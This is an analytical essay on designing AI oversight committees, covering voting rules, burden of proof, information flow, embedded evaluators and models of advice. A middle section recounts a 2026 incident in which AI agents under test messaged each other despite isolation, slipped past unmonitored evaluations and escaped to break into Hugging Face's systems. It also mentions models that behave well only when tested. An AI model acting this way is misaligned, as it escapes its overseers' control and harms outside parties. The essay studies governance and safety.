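Independent members are hard to find partly because few people know the subject. In a forum discussion from around 2013, one commenter listed four scientists they would want on a committee to assess the danger from AI, if each spent hundreds of hours catching up and working through the arguments. The list included Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard AI textbook. The commenter did not know how to get 400 hours of another leading researcher's time. Someone else pointed out that Norvig worked for Google and would be hard to pay.

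A newcomer can probably learn faster today, with better introductions and far more capable systems to examine, but 400 hours is a useful figure for planning. A member giving two hours a week would need almost four years to catch up, which is longer than one term on Meta's board. At 20 hours a week, it would take about five months. A committee that meets for a few days a year therefore has to recruit people who have already done the reading.

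People who devote much of their lives to these issues are not a random sample. Another participant in the same discussion noticed that they tend to be sympathetic to the claims about danger. Good arguments may have convinced them, or they may have entered the field because they already believed the claims. Selection works in the opposite direction at the AI companies, because some of the most worried employees have left.

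An owner could pay a few able people from other fields, such as biosecurity or nuclear safety, to spend half a year learning before they vote. It could also have some members advise without voting, so that a company engineer could explain a test result without helping to decide what to do about it. Schuett and colleagues describe boards with such members, and suggest that a board could give an outside expert a vote on a single issue. They also say that members with a conflict of interest must abstain. An owner has chosen the wrong members if that rule would regularly remove half the committee.

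### What a majority vote can add

A group can judge better than any of its members. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the basic result in 1785. The result assumes that a question has a correct answer, that each member has the same probability, above one half, of finding it, and that the members' errors are independent. The chance that a majority is right then rises with each larger odd number of members and approaches certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. The more often such a coin is tossed, the more likely it is that most of the tosses land on the true side.

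With eleven members, at least six must be right, so the probability of a correct majority is

*P* = Σ C(11, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(11 − *k*), summed from *k* = 6 to 11,

where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of eleven. If each member is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 92% of the time. If each is right 60% of the time, it is right about 75% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the figure falls to about 25%, and the owner would do better to ask one member at random.

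Members who are usually right can still be wrong more often than right on a particular kind of case. The encyclopedia's example is a trial in which the witnesses seem honest but are lying. An AI system that behaves well only because it can tell it is being tested would put a committee in the same position, and adding voters would then make a wrong majority decision more likely.

Adding members who know less can also make the majority less likely to be right. Three members who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority about 90% of the time. If the owner adds two well-known generalists who are right 55% of the time, that drops to about 85%. Nobody has measured these percentages for real committees, so an owner that excludes people for being less competent has to guess who they are, and may guess in its own favour.

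Independence of errors is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose that half the time all eleven members follow one common judgement, perhaps that of the most famous person in the room, which is right 70% of the time. The other half of the time they judge separately, and their majority is right 92% of the time. The committee's accuracy is then 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 92%, or about 81%. If they always follow the common judgement, the committee's accuracy falls to 70%, the same as one member's.

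A secret ballot doesn't solve this, because members who never speak to each other may still have read the same misleading document. Suppose the developer's evidence is sound in four cases out of five, and each member then judges correctly 80% of the time. In the fifth case the evidence is misleading, and each member is right only 30% of the time. Overall, each member is right 70% of the time, while a majority vote is right about 81% of the time with eleven members and about 80% with a thousand. A second source of evidence would help this committee far more than adding members.

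#### Talking before voting

Discussion spreads what each member knows, which is useful when one of them has interviewed the engineers and the rest have read a summary. *Jury Theorems* points out that varied groups gain most from discussion because their members have more to tell each other. *Deliberation and the wisdom of crowds* models discussion and finds that it usually improves a majority's decision. Without discussion, a vote counts widely shared evidence too many times, gives too little weight to members who know more, and misses conclusions that only follow when two people combine what they know. In the cases where discussion doesn't improve the decision, it makes the overcounting worse. A committee could guard against this by having members write down a private estimate and their reasons for it before the meeting, so that they can see whether their estimates all rest on the same test.

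Condorcet's theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer. Whether a model can help someone make a dangerous virus is a factual question, even if the answer is hard to find. Whether a 0.1% risk is worth taking also depends on values, and philosophers disagree about whether such questions have correct answers. A committee should vote on the two questions separately. Otherwise the owner can't tell whether a member who votes no has found a flaw in the tests or just thinks the risk isn't worth taking.

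### How far experts agree after long discussion

The evidence that discussion brings well-informed people closer to agreement on AI risk is poor. Bostrom and colleagues mention a theorem by Robert Aumann, which shows that perfectly rational people cannot disagree if they start with the same beliefs and know each other's conclusions and rationality. Real people start with different beliefs, so the theorem does not guarantee that they will agree, however long they talk.

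From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts on various risks and "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions, estimated threats to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The organisers paid people for persuading others, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find that four months of discussion did not materially move either side. They suspect that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views because nobody would soon prove them wrong.

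Participants in the tournament complained afterwards about hasty written notes, replies that took a week and large teams of mostly anonymous usernames, so it was not much like a committee. One reader noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusual.

The institute then tried something closer to a committee. In April and May 2023 it brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read background papers, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the sceptics' median estimate of an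 existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that the project's arguments were not what had changed their views. *Risk Analysis* later published the work as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025).

Each group understood the other's arguments well enough to summarise them. The two groups also gave almost the same chance, 90% and 88%, that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theory. The worried group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. The project recruited people because they disagreed strongly, so a normal committee might be less divided. But an owner who tries to balance a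 committee would recruit in much the same way.

The institute now also runs a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) repeated a question from the panel's first round in 2025. A committee could also ask its own members the same question twice, to see whether months of working together have brought their views closer.

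Suppose that five of a committee's eleven members are worried about AI, five are sceptical of the danger, and discussion changes nobody's mind. Whoever appoints the eleventh member then decides how the committee votes on the danger from every new system. The jury theorem doesn't apply here because it requires members to make errors independently, and members of the same camp make the same errors.

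A committee can reduce the problem by asking narrower questions. In the tournament, the people most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly closely on 45 shorter-run indicators. In the later project, both groups said they would change their estimates depending on whether evaluators such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The best such question would have closed only about 5% of the gap between their estimates, but committee members can agree that a model has failed a test without agreeing on what will happen by 2100. The committee could also record its members' predictions about each model and score them a year later, which would give the owner some evidence of who tends to be right.

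### Voting rules and the burden of proof

Schuett and colleagues point out that a board may be unable to adopt a decision if it sets too high a majority or quorum, the minimum number of members who must be present for a vote to count. The result can also depend on whether the rules require a majority of all members or only of those present. On a board of ten, a simple majority of all members is six votes, but if seven attend and the rules count only those present, four are enough. An owner who can call a meeting at short notice can then influence the result by choosing the date.

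The committee should also be able to call its own meetings. If only the company can call an emergency meeting, the committee may not learn of an emergency until its next regular meeting. Meta's board must give at least eight weeks' notice of an in-person meeting, but only two days' notice of a remote one, and less in an imminent emergency.

A committee should publish how its members voted, and its dissenters should publish their reasons, with dangerous details removed. Suppose eleven members judge independently, each is right 70% of the time, and the two possible answers were equally likely beforehand. After a 6–5 vote, the majority's answer is only 70% likely to be correct, the same as one member's opinion. After an 8–3 vote, it is nearly 99% likely to be correct. An announcement that "the committee approved the release" leaves out how close the vote was. Members who may not publish a dissent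 can protest only by resigning and giving up their vote.

#### When the committee doesn't decide

A committee that can't reach the required majority still affects what happens next. The table compares voting rules for the same eleven members, each of whom is right 70% of the time about whether a system is dangerous. A two-thirds majority of eleven requires at least eight votes.

| Rule | Dangerous system goes ahead | Safe system held up |
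|---|---|---|
| A simple majority decides | 8% | 8% |
| The system goes ahead unless eight vote to stop it | 43% | 0.4% |
| The system waits unless eight vote to let it go ahead | 0.4% | 43% |

The second and third rules both require a two-thirds majority, so an owner could truthfully describe either as a high standard, but a dangerous system is about a hundred times more likely to get through under the second. Changing the default prevents more of these errors here than replacing every member with a better one. Even if each member were right 80% of the time, the second rule would still let through about 16% of dangerous systems.

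Which rule is best depends on how common dangerous systems are. Suppose that letting a dangerous system through does 1,000 times as much harm as holding up a safe one. If one system in 100 is dangerous, the third rule does the least harm on average, about a ninth as much as the second. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, a simple majority does the least harm, and if one in 10,000 is, the second rule does. The worried people and the sceptics would therefore want different defaults even if they trusted the same committee. An owner should settle the default before any system is waiting for approval, when nobody knows whose launch it will delay.

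The burden of proof can also change the outcome, even with the same members and the same votes. Suppose a company has never checked whether its model can disable the software that monitors it. If the committee must show that the system is dangerous, it has no finding to report and the launch goes ahead, which gives the developer little reason to run the test. If the developer must instead make a safety case, the missing test leaves that case incomplete and the launch is delayed.

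Nobody can prove that a system will never cause harm, so a developer who had to do that could never release anything. The committee should state in advance what the safety case must show, for example that independent testers with a set amount of time could not get the model to help with a biological weapon. It should also have to reply by a deadline and explain any refusal, because otherwise it could easily block a system without giving reasons by not replying.

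A purely advisory committee can't stop anything by staying silent, but an owner can promise to treat no answer as advice to wait. The promise makes most sense for steps that nobody can undo, such as publishing a model's weights. The developer can end a small trial on its own servers within minutes, so it may be enough to let such a trial continue unless the committee objects. Once a model is on sale, the default is usually to keep selling it, and the committee has to make the case for withdrawing it. If approval expired after a year, the developer would again have to make the case for selling the model.

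## What the committee gets to see

Putting the burden of proof on the developer gives it a reason to produce evidence, but the developer still chooses most of what the committee reads. It knows much more than the committee and can exploit that, a problem economists call information asymmetry, which better voting rules and more members won't fix.

### From the test log to the meeting

Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own, gets around a restriction during a test. News of this has to pass through five stages before a committee can respond, and it can get lost at any of them.

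The committee can learn of odd behaviour in a test only if someone notices it. Tests produce far more records than people can read, so developers use automated monitors to pick out such behaviour. If nobody has switched on a monitor for that test, the evidence may stay in a log that nobody opens.

An engineer who notices odd behaviour still has to report it. Such behaviour is common and often turns out to be a harmless bug, so the engineer may fix the immediate problem and move on. A report also takes time to write and may hold up a colleague's project.

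Next, a manager condenses the week's reports into a page. Most of the detail has to go, and important facts can be lost without anyone lying. "Three incidents, all closed" may be accurate and still leave out that the same weakness caused all three. A summary can also hide how little a test covered. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* explains that METR recently assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, could speed up AI research. METR stated explicitly that its summary did not assess the model's alignment. A slide that read "METR has assessed the model" would be true, but a committee member could easily think the assessment covered much more than it did.

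An executive then briefs the committee, often in an hour or two shared with other business. If a problem looks solved, the executive may honestly think the members don't need to hear about it. Finally, the members can ask whatever they like, but they have to know enough to think of the right question, such as whether the agents had done anything similar before.

Suppose each stage passes on an important warning 80% of the time, which sounds respectable. The warning then gets through all five stages only 0.8^5, or about 33%, of the time. Now suppose the engineer can also tell the committee directly. On that route, someone has to notice the problem, the engineer has to pass it on, and the members have to understand it. If the two routes fail independently once someone has noticed, the chance that the warning gets through rises to

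0.8 × [1 − (1 − 0.8^4)(1 − 0.8^2)] ≈ 63%.

These numbers are invented, but they show why a second route helps so much. A problem that nobody notices can't reach the committee by either route, so the chance can't exceed 80%. The second route would help less if engineers who are afraid to tell a manager are also afraid to tell the committee.

Part-time members depend heavily on the people they oversee for information. A member who works two hours a week spends about 100 hours a year on the job, while a full-time executive spends around 2,000. The member can't repeat the tests or read the logs, and so has little to check the executive's account against. An executive who wants few questions from the committee can send it too little information, or send 900 pages the night before a meeting. Members can also lose touch without anyone planning it, if they get to know and trust the people who brief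 them and stop asking for the underlying reports.

### The months before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for about two months. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's recent restructuring, set out the chronology in September. It drew on OpenAI's technical report, a report by METR and Redwood Research (two nonprofits that study AI safety), and press coverage.

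From 12 May, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart were exchanging messages inside its systems. A team noticed this in May but did not understand its significance. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity linked it to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI's repair happened to erase the agents' messages, and the company resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Within days the agents had found another way to communicate.

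The break-in took place over a weekend in mid-July. Hugging Face made it public on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI realised only after that, about a week after the attack, that its models were responsible, and it announced this on 21 July.

The warnings failed at several of the stages described above. OpenAI has acknowledged that its chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, did not run on these evaluations. In May, people noticed the behaviour without seeing why it mattered. In June, the responders knew more but settled the matter themselves, and a manager has little reason to brief a committee on something staff have already judged acceptable. In July, OpenAI patched the server and carried on. One employee later said that "related incidents have been happening for a while", which suggests some staff had got used to them.

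The public does not know what anyone told OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee during these months. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation into the incident, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had heard about the earlier failures or played any part in the decisions that led to the break-in. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the committee had often asked for more data before its final review of a model, and that this had sometimes delayed the model (transcript dated 12 May). Those requests came before a release, whereas the harm in this case came from testing, when there was no release to review.

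If executives told the committee in June and it agreed that the evaluation could continue, the members needed better judgement or more expertise. Their judgement made no difference if nobody told them. OpenAI could show which happened by publishing when it informed the committee and what the committee then did. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to include both in its first annual report on progress towards its mission.

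According to Not For Private Gain, the published details strongly suggest that OpenAI could have foreseen and avoided the incident, though that is easier to see afterwards. Common Dreams reported that OpenAI and other AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, and a committee that received every one of them would have learned very little. A shorter list is possible, though. California has since sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". These are allegations, but a committee could read 80 short reports. The company and the committee therefore need to agree in advance which kinds of incident always go to the members, even if staff have closed the case. Agents communicating when they should be isolated would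 be a good candidate.

The timing of meetings also affects what a committee sees. Hugging Face's announcement came 65 days after the first messages. A committee that met every three months could have met on 5 May and 5 August and missed all of it, unless someone called the members between meetings.

### Staff and documents

A committee with its own staff doesn't have to rely on a quarterly briefing. Three or four staff members with engineering experience could read incident reports every week, sit in on the safety team's meetings, and write a summary for the committee to compare with management's.

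OpenAI's committee may have nobody like this. It consists only of part-time board members, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit it belongs to has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and those it has announced work on grants and general operations. At the same trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, indicated that the nonprofit had no staff for AI safety research. He described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

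This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the committee lacks help. Taylor was answering a question about research staff, and someone can check a company's safety work without doing research. The company must also provide the nonprofit with people and resources at no cost, under an agreement that OpenAI has not published. Staff lent by the company would be better than none, but they would be reviewing colleagues whose goodwill they would need when they returned to their old jobs. A committee should hire its own staff from a budget that the company can't cut after an awkward report. Meta's trust gives its Oversight Board some of this protection.

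All of the nonprofit's ten directors except Kolter also sit on the company's board. Those nine probably know the company better than most outsiders would, since they see its board papers. But hearing management's account at both boards' meetings does not give a director a second source of information. Kolter has the right to observe the company's board meetings but cannot vote in them.

The committee also needs the right to see documents, including the original incident reports, results from tests that the developer decided not to rely on, and written objections from staff. It should be able to ask for any other document without giving a reason, because members can't justify a request unless they already know roughly what the document contains.

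Access to documents is of little use without time to read them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes how two people from METR and one from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At one minute per item, three people working eight-hour days could have read 8,640 of them in six days, or about 12%.

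The investigators therefore handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A committee with a full right to documents but no staff would face the same problem, and its members would have less relevant experience than these investigators.

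### Hearing from employees

An employee can tell the committee things that no document records, for example that everyone on the team expected a test to fail and nobody wanted to run it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, makes a similar point about evaluators who interview employees: "They help you find your blind spots." The committee could ask to see five randomly chosen engineers each quarter, so that nobody has to volunteer and no manager knows which of the five raised a problem.

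Some employees will need to approach the committee themselves, and they have to believe that doing so is safe. Schuett and colleagues thought a board could be very useful to whistleblowers if employees trusted it. That trust became harder to build at OpenAI around the start of October 2026, when the company dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident.

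OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that the three safety researchers it fired "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Common Dreams, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI also said that the misconduct went beyond this and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns.

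The researchers dispute this. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property and called the dismissals "pretextual". In a joint reply, reported in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the group said they had communicated with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite" (the top executives). They said Wang had accidentally clicked on a sensitive email and had told an executive about it. They also denied being the source of a press report about new OpenAI systems whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. They feared their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations, which included keeping its commitment to outside evaluators.

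Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said publicly what information it accuses the researchers of mishandling. A serious breach of confidentiality can justify dismissing even someone who has raised good safety concerns. But OpenAI's directors could check at least one of the researchers' claims, since board members know whether they discussed these contacts. An oversight committee with a right to see the investigation file could examine both sides' evidence and report whether it supported the dismissals, without publishing anything confidential.

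Even if OpenAI's account is correct, other employees may not know what they are allowed to say. A company could reduce the uncertainty with a written rule that telling the committee or its staff about a safety problem never counts as a leak. It could also promise to show the committee its reasons before dismissing anyone who makes such a report. The committee probably shouldn't be able to block the dismissal, since an employee who expected to be fired for poor work could then protect themselves by filing a report. But an executive who has to explain the decision to the committee will find it harder to invent a reason.

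### The promise of employee-like access

Embedded evaluators could give a committee expertise that it would struggle to hire. On 12 September 2026 Altman promised that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in admitting independent evaluators, with what he called "employee-like access". Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, published an open letter setting out the conditions it thought necessary. The signatories included Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton.

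The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) lists the main conditions. Evaluators should have the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as a company's internal assessors. They should be free to publish their results, be protected from retaliation, and be able to speak to the board without obstruction. Each company should admit several evaluators with different specialities. According to Tom's Guide, the evaluators added that none of them should have other significant business with the company. The forum's members hope to do this work themselves, so they would benefit from generous terms. But direct access to the board would help a committee no matter who does the evaluating.

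*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published the same month by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends that assessments run continuously, that evaluators publish detailed reports at least once a quarter, and that there be clear ways to escalate a problem. The assessments should cover at least how the developer monitors its internal agents, what security controls and permissions those agents have, and whether its models are aligned. The first two are directly relevant to what went wrong at OpenAI.

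OpenAI had already tried a small version. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI had the researchers accompanied on site and gave them devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a full internal report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed.

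#### The terms of 16 November

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The table lists each organisation's task, whether OpenAI pays for it, and what the public will see.

| Organisation | Task | Paid by OpenAI | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Yes | Two reports, subject to redaction |
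| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study, of monitoring, is still under discussion | No | Findings, subject to redaction |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training | No | Findings, subject to redaction, with no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training, to find and correct faults | Yes | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

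Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that METR and Transluce may accept credits for computing or for using OpenAI's models. Apollo is sending six people for four months, while Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, which would cover how test results affect decisions to release a model.

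The terms are better than those of the summer pilot in at least one respect. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo may publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how a redaction weakens the report.

The assessors still see far less than an employee can. OpenAI can limit Apollo to agreed models, periods and questions, and can withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* notes that Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according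 to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Von Arx told NPR, the station's network, that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none had access to Slack, where staff message one another.

Even when an approved employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. The rule protects OpenAI from false rumours, but an employee's account of a meeting with no written record may never be published.

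thezvi welcomes the agreements and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An oversight committee needs exactly this information. A safety case might state that monitors cover every cyber evaluation, for example, and the members have to know whether someone actually switched them on. OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under a voluntary White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Korbak called that pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI replied to its critics that no standard for embedded assessments exists yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

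By December, Apollo was dissatisfied. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If so, Apollo may be unable to answer the wider question it set out to study. The same article reports that Transluce did not consider its access employee-like either.

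The events of spring 2026 are a rough test of these terms. If the team that noticed the agents' messages had discussed them on Slack, an evaluator with an employee's access might have found the discussion and asked about it. Under the November terms, an evaluator could still have learned of the messages, since METR chooses its own priorities within the training run it is studying, but it would have taken more luck. The right model and period would have had to be in scope, and the evaluator would then have depended on the records OpenAI supplied or on an approved employee who happened to mention the messages.

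#### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

Anthropic promised its evaluators access comparable to an employee's, so that they could observe training, speak to staff and see how the company builds and deploys its models. It named Accenture as the first evaluator, with Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic will pay for the work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Tom's Guide reports that the two companies have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025.

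Faculty's commercial tie to Anthropic through Accenture conflicts with the evaluators' condition on such ties. Faculty's staff may do excellent work, but Accenture could lose other business if they embarrass Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for access, reporting and funding remain unsettled, and is discussing pilots that nonprofits would fund themselves. Anthropic has promised wide access to an evaluator with a strong commercial tie, while OpenAI has given narrower access to organisations, most of which have less business at risk. Goodfire is a partial exception, because OpenAI pays it for work meant chiefly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

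A committee could avoid some of this by choosing the evaluators itself and paying them from its own budget. The evaluators would still need the company to give them access, but they would no longer need to please its executives to get the next contract. The committee would also receive their first report before management had summarised it.

#### Security and confidentiality

The companies have real reasons for limiting access. Every additional person with access adds some risk that a model's weights will leak. Companies also worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to a rival, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. OpenAI says its rules balance deep access against security, confidentiality and the independence of the assessments.

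These concerns justify some restrictions more than others. Company devices that stay on site make it harder to copy files, and a cooling-off period before an evaluator can join a rival would address much of the worry about trade secrets. OpenAI's protocols include both a secure on-site environment and cooling-off periods. With those safeguards in place, the company seems to have less reason to also choose whom an evaluator may interview. Access to Slack is a harder question because employees discuss colleagues and private matters there. If they expected outsiders to read everything, they might stop writing frankly or move to another app. Evaluators could instead search for messages about an agreed list of safety topics and ask for the surrounding conversation when they find something.

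When management and an evaluator disagree about access, management shouldn't have the final say. The oversight committee could decide such disputes, since its job already includes reviewing confidential evidence. In a step toward this, OpenAI will give its Safety and Security Committee access to the assessors' full reports and let it speak to the assessors directly, according to Infobae. The members could start by asking each assessor which access requests OpenAI had turned down, and why.

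## Can advice alone move the owner?

A committee can read every report and still have no effect on the owner's decisions. A sceptic would say that an owner follows the advice it already agrees with and ignores the rest. A high rate of agreement doesn't refute this, because an owner that has already decided to launch will also "follow" a committee that recommends launching. The test is how the owner responds to recommendations it disagrees with.

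### When an owner defers to an adviser

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain why someone with the right to decide may let another person decide in practice. They call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority". For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's directors, but the directors may depend on the top executives, who often approve whatever their divisions propose.

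In their model, a principal and an agent each try to find out how several possible projects would turn out. The principal succeeds with probability *k* and the agent with probability *m*. If the principal succeeds, she picks the project she likes best. If only the agent succeeds, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts it, because some of the other projects would be disastrous and she can't tell which. The agent therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *k*)*m*, although she could overrule him at any time.

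The value of his advice to her also depends on how closely their aims match. Let *B* be the value of her best project and *a* the share of that value she can expect from his favourite. Before the cost of her own research, her expected benefit is

*B*[*k* + (1 − *k*)*ma*].

Suppose *a* is 0.8, the owner finds the answer 20% of the time, and its committee finds it 90% of the time. In 72% of cases the committee finds the answer when the owner doesn't. The owner then gets 78% of *B* instead of 20%, so it would be foolish to ignore the committee. If the owner instead finds the answer 90% of the time and the committee 30%, the committee finds an answer the owner missed in only 3% of cases, and the owner's benefit rises from 90% of *B* to 92%.

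An AI company is usually closer to the second case, since it has the model, the logs and the engineers. But the chief executive hasn't read the logs either, and may approve a launch because the engineers say it is ready. The engineers then have the real authority, and the committee competes with them for the attention of an executive who can't easily check what either says. Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency both increase a subordinate's real authority. In the week before a launch, this favours the engineers because they are in the building every day.

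A committee with its own staff might still know more than the chief executive about one particular test. Even then, the owner will defer only if it thinks the committee has roughly the same goals. An owner that would accept a 2% risk of disaster has little reason to trust a committee that would stop at 0.1%. The owner is therefore most likely to listen to a committee with similar goals, even though it needs that kind of committee least.

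Being ignored can also make a committee worse. In the model, the agent's gain from doing research is proportional to 1 − *k*, the chance that the principal will need him. If *k* rises from 50% to 90%, that gain falls by four-fifths. Committee members who expect the owner to decide without them will put less work into reading test logs, which gives the owner more reason to ignore them.

One of Aghion and Tirole's results supports keeping a committee advisory. An agent who knows something useful will keep it from a principal who can overrule him if their aims differ enough, because she would overrule him more often if she were better informed. He has less to fear from telling her if he has the final say. By the same reasoning, a developer may be more open with a committee that can't block its launch. However, OpenAI limited what its embedded assessors could see even though they had no power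 to stop anything, so lacking the power to block doesn't by itself guarantee that a committee gets good information.

An owner that knows little can still withhold approval. Aghion and Tirole mention a case in which one of the plausible projects would harm the principal. She can refuse to approve anything until the agent shows her checkable evidence that rules out the harmful one. An owner could demand the same of its own developers and ask the committee to check the evidence. The committee would then matter because it made the owner harder to mislead, even if the owner never deferred to it.

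### Advice from someone with different aims

Suppose the committee does know something the owner doesn't, but the owner suspects it of exaggerating. Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed this problem in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In their model, the adviser can send any message without direct penalty, and the other side can't check it. Economists call such messages cheap talk.

In a hypothetical case, a new model needs between 0 and 20 weeks of further testing, and the owner considers every length equally likely. The committee knows what length the owner would choose if it had the committee's information, but always wants one week more. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual length and the length it wants.

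The committee can't simply report the number. If the owner believed it, the committee would add a week to get the delay it prefers. The owner would expect this and subtract a week, so the committee would add two, and so on. A vaguer message can still work, because exaggerating would then lead to a much longer delay than even the committee wants.

To see how vague the message has to be, put the delay on a scale from 0 to 1 and call the gap between the two sides' aims *b*. The committee divides the scale into *N* intervals and reports only which one contains the true value. The owner responds with the midpoint of that interval. At the boundary between two intervals, the committee must be indifferent between the owner's two responses, so its preferred delay has to lie halfway between them. This makes each interval 4*b* longer than the one below it. If the shortest has length *l*, the lengths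 add up to

*Nl* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1.

Since *l* must be positive, *N* messages are possible only if

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

A gap of one week in twenty means *b* = 0.05. With three messages the left side is 0.6, and with four it is 1.2, so the owner can distinguish at most three. These are "short" (under 2.7 weeks), "medium" (2.7 to 9.3 weeks) and "long" (over 9.3 weeks), and the owner responds with delays of 1.3, 6 and 14.7 weeks. If the true value is two weeks, the committee would like a delay of three. Honestly saying "short" gets it 1.3 weeks, which is closer to three than the six weeks it would get by saying "medium".

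With a gap of six weeks, *b* = 0.3, and even two messages would make the left side 1.2. The committee's advice then cannot inform the owner, which chooses ten weeks whatever it hears. The table uses a formula from *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) to show how much of the owner's expected squared error the advice can remove.

| Gap between preferred delays | Messages the owner can distinguish | Error removed |
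|---|---|---|
| 0.2 weeks (*b* = 0.01) | 7 | 96% |
| 1 week (*b* = 0.05) | 3 | 81% |
| 2 weeks (*b* = 0.1) | 2 | 63% |
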